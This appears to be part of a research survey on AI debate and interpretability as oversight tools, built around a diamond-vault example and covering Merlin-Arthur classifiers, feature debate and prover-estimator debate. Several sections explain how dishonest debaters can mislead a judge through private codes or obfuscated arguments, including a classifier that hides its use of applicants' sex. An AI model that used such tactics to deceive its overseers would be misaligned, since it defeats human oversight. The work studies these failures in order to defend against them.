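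The need for such tools is growing, though. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a debate limited to what they write will miss more of that reasoning.

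### An opponent with a rival reading

A translator produces a description for every word of a transcript, and each description makes many claims, some of them false. No judge could check them all, but Bob only has to find one false claim that Alice's case depends on. He could show that the claim appears at one word and nowhere nearby, or that deleting it barely worsens the reconstruction. The second check is weak evidence by itself, because deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones only on average in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, and the pattern was noisy. If Alice relied on an oracle, Bob could ask it the same question in different words. Simple rewording changed the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles by as much as 10%.

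The opponent, Bob, could do more by offering a rival reading of the same activation. If the translator reads it as "the diamond is on the pedestal", Bob might propose "the camera shows a diamond". More descriptions from the translator will not show which reading is correct.

An intervention might show whether the pattern stands for the diamond itself or only for its picture. Suppose the pedestal has a scale with a dial in the camera's view. Bob asks the developers to take a scene with a real diamond, remove the pattern from the predictor's activations, and let the predictor finish its forecast. If the pattern stands for the diamond itself, the dial in the forecast should drop to zero. If it stands only for the picture, the diamond should vanish from the forecast video but the dial reading should stay the same. The judge can read the dial without knowing anything about activations.

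Both debaters would have to commit to their predictions beforehand, because interventions fail often enough that the loser could otherwise blame the method. They should also try a random change of the same size, in case any change that large makes the dial fall. Even a clean result would rule out only Bob's reading. The dial would also fall if the pattern meant "a diamond or a fake of the same weight", and Bob would have to think of that possibility and find another measurement to test it.

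Nobody appears to have tried this in a debate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their own edits to check readings they had already formed, and their auditing agents worked without an opponent. Researchers have run debates about a network's learned features, but only for image classifiers. The deliberately flawed model from the auditing test would be a good place to start, because its makers know what is wrong with it. One debater could defend the true account of its behaviour and another a false one, and both could order interventions. Researchers could then measure whether the judge does better than she would with the translator alone, or with a single adviser who has the same tools.

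### When the judge and the model share no words

A translator that writes in English will produce English words whether or not they fit the model's concepts. Researchers in automated planning, the field that studies how programs choose sequences of actions, have worked on explanation for cases where the user and the machine start with no shared vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2022) proposes one method, in which the user supplies the words and the program runs experiments to find which of them matter.

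In the vault example, the owner picks some concepts, such as "the lights are on", "the door is unlocked" and "the diamond is on the pedestal", and gives examples of scenes where each is true and where it is false. A small classifier learns each concept from the examples. The owner then asks why the system rejected a plan she likes, in which a guard hands the diamond to a jeweller at noon. The program simulates her plan and finds that the handover fails.

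It then lists every concept that was false when the handover failed, such as "the lights are on" and "the diamond is on the pedestal." Next, the program simulates the handover in many other situations. If the handover ever succeeds in the dark, the program crosses off "the lights are on." If the diamond was on the pedestal every time the handover worked, that concept stays, and the program tells the owner that her plan failed because the handover needs the diamond on the pedestal. If her plan had worked but been less efficient than the system's, the program would explain the difference in the same vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues tried the method on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on versions of the puzzle game *Sokoban*.

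The owner's question works like Bob's rival reading, because it gives the program a specific alternative to test. But the explanation connects her concepts to what happens in the simulation, and doesn't establish which of the program's internal variables, if any, correspond to them. The classifiers also learn from her labels, so a good enough fake would fool them. The classifier would then label the diamond as on the pedestal when the handover failed, and the concept would never be added to the list. The program might end up with no explanation. That result would still be useful, because it would show the owner that the plan failed for a reason none of her concepts captures, and that she may need a new one.

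## Debates over a classifier's learned features

Researchers have had two systems debate using pieces of a network's internal state as evidence, mostly for networks that classify images. The stakes are lower in telling a cat from a dog than in guarding a diamond, but the difficulty is the same because the pieces come from the network and nobody has said what they mean in human terms. These experiments give some idea of how much such a debate can teach a person about the network. Closely related work has found that an arguer and a judge can also reach right answers without exchanging evidence.

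### Cat features against dog features

Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, start with a trained classifier that they want to explain. Its first part turns a photograph into a set of vectors, and its second part turns those vectors into class scores. The vectors can take any values, which would give the debaters unlimited possible arguments. The researchers therefore learn a codebook for each class, a short list of typical vectors. They replace each vector from the photograph with the nearest entry in the predicted class's codebook. They train a simpler classifier, the surrogate, to reproduce the original's predictions from codebook entries alone.

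Two agents then argue about the prediction. If the classifier's first choice is "cat" and its second choice is "dog", the proponent argues for "cat" with entries from the cat codebook, and the opponent argues for "dog" with entries from the dog codebook. They take turns adding one entry. The debate stops when the agents agree, or when new entries are so similar to earlier ones that they add almost nothing.

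Each agent has a private classifier that takes in the entries so far and outputs its confidence in the original prediction. When the opponent plays an entry, the proponent compares its confidence in "cat" before and after. If the confidence rises, the proponent records the entry as support for "cat", even though the opponent played it as an attack. The exchanges are "free" in this sense. Kori and his coauthors give the example of two people discussing a pizzeria. One mentions pineapple on the pizza as a reason to stay away, and the other, who likes pineapple, takes it as a reason to go.

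This freedom makes sense when the two sides have different ontologies, because they may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. But somebody then has to decide which conclusion is right, and these exchanges have no judge. Each agent's reward comes from its own private classifier. The proponent's reward is its confidence in the prediction, and the opponent's is the negative of its own confidence. If the proponent's confidence is 0.8 and the opponent's is 0.3, their rewards are 0.8 and −0.3, which do not add up to zero. An agent can do well just because its own classifier keeps favoring its side, so this is a debate only in a loose sense.

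The viewer gets no definitions either, and has to interpret each entry from a region the software highlights in the photograph. If the highlight covers a cat's ear, she will probably think "ear", but the entry might stand for a pointed shape, a texture of fur or the edge between the animal and the background. Kori and colleagues consider the regions semantically meaningful. They suggest that domain experts could attach meanings to the entries in future work, which is the step a translation map would need most.

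### Four scores

Kori and colleagues score the exchanges in four ways:

- **Correctness** is how often the surrogate names the true class when it gets all of an image's codebook entries.
- **Completeness** is how often the surrogate agrees with the original classifier when it gets only the entries from the exchange.
- **Consensus** is how often the two agents end up favouring the same class.
- **Pro persuasion rate** is how often the opponent ends up favouring the class that the proponent favoured at the start.

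The agents are trained to disagree, so high consensus is a bad sign. It suggests that information about one class has leaked into the codebook of another.

The researchers tested the method on photographs of animal and human faces, using two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. In the "fair" condition, they trained the network on correct labels. In the "biased" condition, they switched 10% of the labels at random. In the "random" condition, they left the network untrained, with random weights.

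| Images and network | Condition | Accuracy of original | Correctness | Completeness | Consensus | Pro persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, ResNet-18 | Fair | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| | Biased | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| | Random | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Animals, DenseNet-121 | Fair | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| | Biased | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
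| | Random | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Humans, ResNet-18 | Fair | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| | Biased | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| | Random | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Humans, DenseNet-121 | Fair | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| | Biased | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| | Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The completeness scores are the most impressive in the table, at least 0.96 for every fairly trained network. On the two fairly trained DenseNets, four standard tools that mark the influential parts of an image had completeness scores between 0.54 and 0.74.

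However, completeness is also 0.97 for a DenseNet that has learned nothing. The score is correct, because a random network also makes predictions and the exchange reproduces them. A high score is therefore no evidence that the entries stand for anything a person would recognize.

The surrogate also seems to be a poor copy of some of the networks, so a debate that describes it accurately may still misdescribe the original. The biased DenseNet classifies 61% of human faces correctly, while its surrogate, given all the entries, classifies 91% correctly. If the researchers scored both against the same labels, the two must disagree on at least 30% of the human faces. By the same reasoning, the fair DenseNet and its surrogate disagree on at least 18% of the animal faces.

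Consensus is higher in the biased condition than in the fair one for all four pairs of images and network, as expected if switched labels mix up the codebooks. Kori and colleagues also conclude that agents agree less often about "uncertain" (random) networks. I would not rely on this conclusion, because two of the four random networks produced slightly or clearly more consensus than their fairly trained counterparts.

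### Other debates inside a network

An earlier system from the same group was closer to a real debate. In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022), the players share one codebook, the game is zero-sum, and the surrogate is in effect the judge. After each pair of moves, the surrogate makes a prediction from those two entries alone. If its confidence in the predicted class is close to its confidence with all the entries, the proponent gains a point and the opponent loses one. Otherwise the opponent gains the point. Another point depends on whose final claim matches the surrogate's prediction from everything the players revealed.

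In the paper's main example, the proponent points to a cat's ears and eyes, and the opponent points to its fur, forehead and nose, which could also belong to a dog. The researchers added these labels themselves, and they warn that with complex images the features may have no meaning people can understand. Short debates also left a lot out. In one test on simple shapes, completeness was 0.55 after four steps, 0.80 after six and 0.85 after ten.

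The group later moved away from this design. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, by Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, argues that the surrogate and the codebook made Visual Debates less faithful and harder to interpret. In the newer system, agents cooperate instead of debating. They pick out whole objects from scenes of simple shapes, and the system classifies each scene from those objects alone. People who saw only the explanations guessed the system's prediction every time. But the system was less accurate, scoring 70% on one test compared with 84% for an ordinary network. Whole objects are easy to name because people already have the concept of an object, so this approach would help least where the network's concepts are unfamiliar.

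*Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) uses labelled training images as the arguments. An image of a cat supports the label "cat" and attacks the other labels. The viewer can at least see what each argument is, but not which properties of the image determine its strength.

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, look for disagreement inside a single language model, without any debaters. The prompt is a claim followed by the words "The statement is True or False:". For each of the last few words and each layer except the final one, the method checks whether the model's activations lean towards "True" or "False", and treats the result as an argument. A fixed formula then combines the arguments, counting agreement between neighbours as support and disagreement as attack.

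Averaged over six datasets, the outcome matched the model's own answer 83.6% of the time for Llama-8B, 92.4% for Mistral-7B and 96.6% for Llama-13B. Averaging the leanings gave 80.0%, 90.8% and 90.0%, so the argumentative structure added about two to seven percentage points. Chen and colleagues also used the patterns of disagreement to detect false answers. Their detector scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same as an existing probe. They acknowledge that their method is not significantly more faithful than simpler ones.

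In a side experiment more relevant to translation, the researchers replaced their method of reading the activations with one that others had trained to match a model's final output. Agreement with the model's answers rose from 86.6% to 93.2% on three datasets, but the score for detecting false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67. A method that better predicts a model's answer can evidently be worse at revealing whether the answer is true. Because every argument in this system amounts to "true" or "false", a person can learn where in the model the disagreement lies, but not what it is about.

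### Sea for boats, sky for islands

An arguer and judge can also score highly on agreement or accuracy through a private code, in which signals that carry no evidence in themselves lead the judge to the right answer. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both kinds of picture. Merlin sees the whole picture and shows one piece of it to Arthur, who has to say whether the picture contains a boat or an island.

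If Merlin and Arthur are trained together only to maximize Arthur's accuracy, they may learn a code in which Merlin shows a patch of sea when the image contains a boat and a patch of sky when it contains an island. Arthur is then always right, even though a patch of sea is no evidence of a boat. Anyone who studied the patches to learn how Arthur tells boats from islands would be misled.

To prevent this, Wäldchen and colleagues add an adversary, Morgana, who picks pieces of the picture to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur doesn't know whether Merlin or Morgana sent a piece, and he may answer "Don't know!" When the picture contains a boat, Morgana shows him the sky and he says "island". He can protect himself only by answering "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, and then Merlin has to show him the boat.

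Two numbers measure how well this works. Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the right class when Merlin chooses the feature. This is different from Kori and colleagues' completeness score. Soundness is the probability that Arthur avoids naming a wrong class when Morgana chooses the feature, either because he names the right one or because he says "Don't know!" The code of sea and sky has perfect completeness and zero soundness. Researchers can measure both numbers on test images without understanding the features.

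Private codes occur in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to train a hiring classifier that accepted only men. Merlin could reveal one fact about each applicant, and they penalized him for revealing the applicant's sex. When they ignored soundness, he revealed education for men and working hours for women. Every record contained both facts, so Arthur could tell an applicant's sex from which one Merlin chose. An auditor who read these explanations might have concluded that the system cared about education and working hours. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty stopped him again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

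### What the scores guarantee

A feature's precision is the probability that a random image containing it belongs to the same class as the image Merlin took it from. If boats and islands are equally common, a patch of sea has a precision of 1/2, which is no better than a coin toss. The best possible precision is 1.

Wäldchen and colleagues' min-max theorem connects precision to Arthur's mistakes. Fix Merlin's strategy M, and let

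ε = min over Arthur's rules, max over Morgana's strategies, of P(Arthur fails),

where Arthur fails on an image if Merlin does not convince him of the right class or Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. The theorem states that there is a set of images with total probability at least 1 − ε within which Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1. If ε is 0.02, for example, one could discard 2% of the images, and in the rest Merlin's feature would always settle the class.

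If we keep only the images on which Arthur's best rule never fails, then a feature that Merlin uses to convince him that one of them shows a boat cannot also appear in an island picture we kept. If it did, Morgana could show Arthur that feature in the island picture and fool him into answering "boat", so we would not have kept that picture.

However, the images one has to discard can matter a great deal. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a class of pictures that show either one fruit or many fish, and a second class that shows either one fish or many fruits. With six kinds of each, the first class has one picture of each fruit alone and one picture of all six fish. The second has one picture of each fish alone and one of all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This strategy fails only on the two group pictures, so ε is 2/14, or 1/7. Yet every fruit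 and every fish appears once in each class, so each feature has a precision of only 1/2 over the whole collection.

They call this quirk asymmetric feature correlation. The measure for the fruits uses only the pictures that contain fruit. The second class has one such picture, which contains every fruit. The first class has six, and each fruit appears in one of them. The ratio of a fruit's frequency in the second class's fruit pictures to its frequency in the first's is therefore 1 to 1/6, or 6. The asymmetric feature correlation κ is roughly the largest such ratio for any set of features in the data.

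A second theorem bounds the average precision over all the images. Let ε_c and ε_s be Arthur's error rates with Merlin and with Morgana, each taken for the class where it is worse. If the classes are equally common and Morgana is as good as Merlin at finding persuasive features, then

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s).

In the example, both error rates are 1/7 and κ is 6, so the theorem guarantees a precision of only 0.36. With the same error rates and κ = 1, it would guarantee 0.71. Nobody can currently confirm that a real dataset has a small κ, although Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover sets of features like the fruits. The bound also weakens if Morgana is less capable than Merlin, because a code she fails to find isn't penalized.

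### Eight images in a ring

An ordinary debate can fail to prevent private codes because the judge sees what both sides reveal, even though a dishonest debater plays much the same part as Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with images in a chain. The features at the two ends of the chain each occur in only one image and so do reveal its class, but joining the ends into a ring removes this flaw.

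In one example, eight images form a ring that alternates between boats and islands. Each image shares one feature with each neighbour, so it has two features, and Merlin always sends the one it shares with its clockwise neighbour.

| Image | Class | Anticlockwise feature | Clockwise feature, which Merlin sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boat | H | A |
| 2 | Island | A | B |
| 3 | Boat | B | C |
| 4 | Island | C | D |
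| 5 | Boat | D | E |
| 6 | Island | E | F |
| 7 | Boat | F | G |
| 8 | Island | G | H |

Each feature occurs in one boat picture and one island picture, so by itself it gives no information about the class. Suppose the judge sees both sides' features together and the true image is number 1, a boat. Merlin sends A. If Morgana sends H, the judge knows the image is number 1, because no other image contains both A and H. If Morgana also sends A, or sends nothing, the judge has only A, which occurs in images 1 and 2. But A is the clockwise feature of image 1, and Merlin always sends the clockwise feature, so the judge again answers "boat".

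The same reasoning works for every image, so the judge is right whatever Morgana does. When Morgana sends the other feature, the two features together are real evidence to anyone who knows the collection, but when she repeats Merlin's feature, the judge gets the answer entirely from the code.

The code fails if the judge must answer from each side's feature alone, without knowing who sent it. With image 1, Merlin sends A and the judge answers "boat". Morgana sends H, which the code assigns to image 8, so the judge answers "island". She can mislead the judge this way on all eight images.

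No other rule makes the code work. If the judge takes A to mean a boat, Morgana can send A from image 2, which is an island. If Merlin always sends the clockwise feature, the judge can avoid both kinds of failure on at most four of the eight images. Even if Merlin can choose the direction separately for each image, the maximum rises only to five.

When Kori and colleagues measure completeness, their surrogate also receives both agents' entries together. The surrogate, the codebooks and the agents all learn during the same training, so an entry's meaning can change as training proceeds. There is no evidence that the agents developed a code, but a high completeness score could not rule one out.

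### A judge who keeps her own meanings

Merlin's code works only if the judge knows it. Suppose the judge knows all eight images but not that Merlin prefers the clockwise feature. If Morgana repeats his A, the judge can only guess between images 1 and 2. She will be wrong half of the time, so Merlin will have a reason to look for better evidence. A judge who settles what the features mean before the debaters start training, and does not change her mind afterwards, gives them no code to exploit. The judge in Irving and colleagues' game with handwritten digits had learned to read pixels before the debaters trained, so they could not give the pixels a new meaning.

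Keeping meanings fixed is harder when the features come from inside a network. A human judge has a settled meaning for "sea", but none for the fortieth entry in a codebook. If she judges hundreds of debates and learns the right answer after each, she may start to notice that a certain kind of highlight goes with "cat". She might be learning one of the network's real concepts or just the debaters' habits, and her accuracy would rise either way. A model that stands in for her and trains on the correct answers could pick up such habits even more easily. Developers could test for this by having a new judge, who has never seen these debaters, rule on each side's features separately. A drop in accuracy would be a reason to look for a code, but not proof of one, since the new judge might lack a concept that the first had learned.

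Another option is to have the debaters use words that already have a meaning. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) uses named concepts instead of pixels in the Merlin-Arthur game. For photographs, a separate pretrained model scores how well each phrase in a fixed vocabulary fits the image, and Merlin shows Arthur 32 of these scores. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, completeness was 83%, compared with 15% when Merlin had to use pixels, and soundness was above 99.9%. On a larger set with 1,000 categories, completeness was 67%, compared with 35% for pixels and 76% for an ordinary network.

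The vocabulary is fixed, but the pretrained model determines what its concepts mean, and Turan and colleagues caution that these meanings can differ from what experts mean by the same words. Arthur is also a trained network, so he may use a concept's score in ways that have little to do with its name. Turan and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorems need assumptions about κ and Morgana's strength that generally can't be checked from the data.

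Soundness also doesn't protect against a feature that goes with the right answer throughout training for the wrong reason. Turan and colleagues trained their system on scenes in which an irrelevant property, such as the colour grey, always accompanied a certain class. Accuracy was 99.4% on scenes with this link and 94.2% on scenes without it. Adding just 105 training scenes without the link raised accuracy on such scenes to 97.1%. The SmartVault's owner can't add training scenes showing fakes that fool every camera, so Merlin could show "looks like a diamond" every time and still have perfect completeness and soundness on her labelled scenes.

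## Arguments too large for the debaters or the judge to check

A debate can go wrong even if Alice and Bob have no private code and the judge understands every word they use. Suppose Alice correctly says that a pattern spread over ten thousand of the predictor's activations means the diamond is gone. The argument for this translation may be too long to present. Or Bob may insist that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, and Alice may be unable to show quickly that it doesn't.

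### Two switches out of three

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, showed how length alone can defeat the truth in a simple game they call feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity that depends on them. Each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing features, N each. Lying about a feature doesn't pay, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge knows how likely each world was at the start and updates her belief correctly on each feature, although she ignores the debaters' motives for choosing it. If she ends up expecting the value b, Alice's score is

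|b − Bob's answer| − |b − Alice's answer|,

and Bob's score is the negative of hers. Each of them therefore wants an answer close to whatever the judge will believe.

Say a lamp is wired to three switches so that it is on only when an odd number of them are up. All three are up, and each debater may reveal two features. Alice says the lamp is on and reveals the positions of two switches. Bob reveals the colour of the walls and the height of the ceiling. As far as the judge knows, the third switch is equally likely to be up or down, so she still gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on, as she did before the debate. With one more turn, Alice could have revealed the third switch and shown that the lamp was on.

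Kovařík and Carey proved that N turns for each debater are always enough if the question depends on at most N features. For some questions that depend on N + 1 features, the debate's answer is off by 1/2 on average and, in the worst case, as wrong as possible.

Some questions also favour one side. Suppose the vault is secure only if all ten of its locks are shut, each lock is as likely to be open as shut, and each debater has three turns. If all ten are shut, Alice can reveal only three, which raises the judge's belief that the vault is secure from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. Bob wins by answering "no" and keeping quiet about the locks. He can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that happens to have an equally unlikely fix, such as a defect in a lock that someone has already repaired. Alice then has to use a turn to point out the repair. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures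 by swapping the order of the speakers. If the scores change much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

A translation would behave like the lamp if each activation could reverse the meaning of the others. The judge would then learn almost nothing from seeing a few hundred of the ten thousand activations.

Kovařík and Carey point out, however, that real debaters can make high-level claims as well as reveal features, and that later turns may prove those claims false. With ten thousand switches, Alice could state whether the number of raised switches in each half is odd or even, and Bob could pick the half he disputes. The halving procedure from the debate about the thousand cells would bring them to a single switch in 14 rounds. But it works only if Bob can tell which half of Alice's claim is false. He can do that here by counting switches, but many claims can't be checked by counting.

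### A mistake that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which human debaters ran into this difficulty. Pairs of people debated physics problems before judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a fixed structure of claims and objections made it harder to dodge questions, and cross-examination made it harder to use a word in two senses. Then the researchers found a tactic that no rule stopped, the obfuscated argument. Both debaters knew its conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

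Such arguments are easy to produce. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a related claim A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but even Alice doesn't know which. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is false. She can defend each claim with another pair of the same kind, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, 127 of them true.

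If an argument has 100 steps and one flaw in an unknown place, an honest Bob can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. If the judge starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and finds nothing wrong with one random step, her confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.3%. After 50 steps without a flaw, it is 67%. She has to check 89 of the 100 steps to become 90% confident, so the debate saves her very little work.

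The number of flaws matters more than the argument's length. If the false argument had 20 bad steps out of 100, ten random checks would find at least one about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if its conclusion would still hold despite a few errors, or if the debaters could find an error even if there were only one.

A simple example uses the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these statements is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than running the test.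 The physics arguments had no similar sign of dishonesty to point out, because honest arguments about the same problems were also long and depended on many steps all being right. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

### Ten thousand activations

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to a difference in concepts. An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer even when she could not write down a reasonably short argument that a layperson could check at every step. Her concepts keep her own reasoning short, and she may trust them because of long experience rather than a proof from simpler ideas. The SmartVault's predictor is an extreme case. It has its concepts because they improved its forecasts over a huge amount of video, and there may be no other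 argument for them.

Part of Alice's claim about the ten thousand activations is arithmetic. If the pattern is a weighted sum of the activations, both debaters can compute every partial sum, so Bob can find any mistake in the addition. It is harder for Alice to defend the claim that, in every scene the predictor might face, the sum is high when the diamond is gone and low when it isn't.

A claim about every scene is much like a claim about every possible factor. A dishonest Alice could propose a false map and say that it has no exceptions among the daytime scenes or the nighttime scenes. Bob may have good reason to think there is an exception, perhaps because many similar maps have failed, but he may be unable to find one. If he picks the nighttime scenes, Alice divides them into scenes with a guard and scenes without. An honest Alice with the correct map would have to make the same kind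 of argument, and a dishonest Bob could make the same vague complaint. The judge will accept false maps if she tends to believe Alice and reject correct ones if she tends to believe Bob.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to have Alice write out the complete argument, as in the doubly efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Each step must be one that a person could judge, so she can't rely on claims she has never worked through. In the 100-step example, Bob checks every step and the judge checks only the one he disputes. In the primes example, Alice loses because a complete list of failed divisions would be too long for her to write.

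However, an argument in human terms may be far longer than the model's own reasoning. If the predictor recognizes a theft in one pass through its network, writing out the same inference in terms of locks, light and glass could take more text than anyone can generate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later compared this to asking a programmer to document all her code so completely that the documentation already answers every plausible criticism.

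### An opponent who only has to estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob win without finding the flaw. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in their main theorem and changed a key definition, and the protocol now works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
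2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a leaf claim, which the judge decides.

In each round, Alice scores if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, she scores if the judge's ruling differs from Bob's probability in the direction she predicted. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

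Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice presents her 100 steps all at once. Bob says that exactly one is false and that he has no idea which, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that her conclusion is false. Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. The first happens 99% of the time, so her average gain is

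0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Betting the other way also gains her nothing on average. She can profit only if she knows something about where the flaw is.

An honest Alice does only slightly better. If all 100 steps are true and Bob lies by saying that one is false, she bets that 99% is too low and always gains 0.01. Bob loses almost nothing, even though he is completely wrong about her conclusion. He would lose more in the earlier example, where two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim. To deny that a majority supports it, he would have to doubt a quarter of the supporting papers, so Alice could find one he underrates by at least 0.25.

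Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρε.

For a claim that needs all 100 steps to be true, ρ is 100. For the claim about the papers, it is 4.

If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at each of its d levels, telling the truth earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Against a good enough Bob, no strategy earns her more than

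P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. If she is right only 80% of the time, she therefore earns at most about 80% of what honesty would guarantee. This upper limit doesn't require stability. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one win.

Stability also determines how much training is necessary. A tree of claims eight levels deep, in which each claim rests on three others, has 6,561 leaf claims. If each claim needs all three of its supports, ρ is 3, and getting a useful training signal takes about 3⁸ = 6,561 debates, ignoring constant factors. If all three supports are true and any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5, and it takes about 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 debates. The number of supports per claim has to stay small, because the theorem's bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each additional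 support.

### What the theorem does not supply

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can do it. Developers would have to hope that training produces him. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, wants to work on this problem, since debate would be useless if practical training could not reach its safe equilibria. It hopes to prove that training methods such as debate converge to a low risk of unsafe behaviour as training time and data increase. These proofs would rest on assumptions about training, and Resolution does not expect to prove such results for neural networks themselves.

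Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't. This is another reason to build both debaters from copies of the predictor.

Barnes praised the technical work in the same discussion, but did not think it solved her original examples. A judge could stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to do this without also rejecting long, fragile arguments that are honest, and the new protocol rejects many of those. Irving seems to agree. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, so experiments with them may not show how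 much trouble obfuscation will cause.

### Is a translation stable?

Some translations probably have stable arguments. If a theft changes many of the predictor's variables, such as the thief's position, the weight of his pack and what the police will find in the morning, Alice can present each as separate evidence that the diamond is gone. Her conclusion would still hold if she were wrong about one of them.

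But in the case that matters most to the owner, the screen holds and nobody notices the theft. The video, the alarms and the guard's report all suggest that the diamond is on its pedestal, and perhaps only a small group of internal variables suggests otherwise. Alice's argument reaches the wrong conclusion if it weighs all the evidence equally. If it relies on the small group instead, a single mistake about what those variables mean would overturn it.

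Barnes gave an example, which she credited to Christiano, of knowledge that might have no argument that is both short and stable. In unsupervised translation, a system learns to translate between two languages without any text that exists in both. The system might be right about a word because the whole dictionary fits together, but have no short list of reasons to give someone who speaks only one of the languages. Mapping the predictor's concepts to human ones is this kind of translation wherever people have no scenes they can label with confidence.

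Alice could try to make her argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this works if each claim has enough independent evidence, because a majority vote then corrects the errors. Suppose five tests each detect a fake diamond 90% of the time. If they fail independently, three or more will miss a fake less than 1% of the time. If they all rely on how the stone reflects light, the same fake can fool all five, and the vote is wrong 10% of the time. The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, and when Alice builds stability by voting, safety depends on that independence too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. They say debate may not prevent this,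 partly because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Human judgement as a black box

All these theorems treat the judge as an oracle, or black box, so their proofs must relativize. In complexity theory, a proof relativizes if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. Irving discusses this requirement in a 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*.

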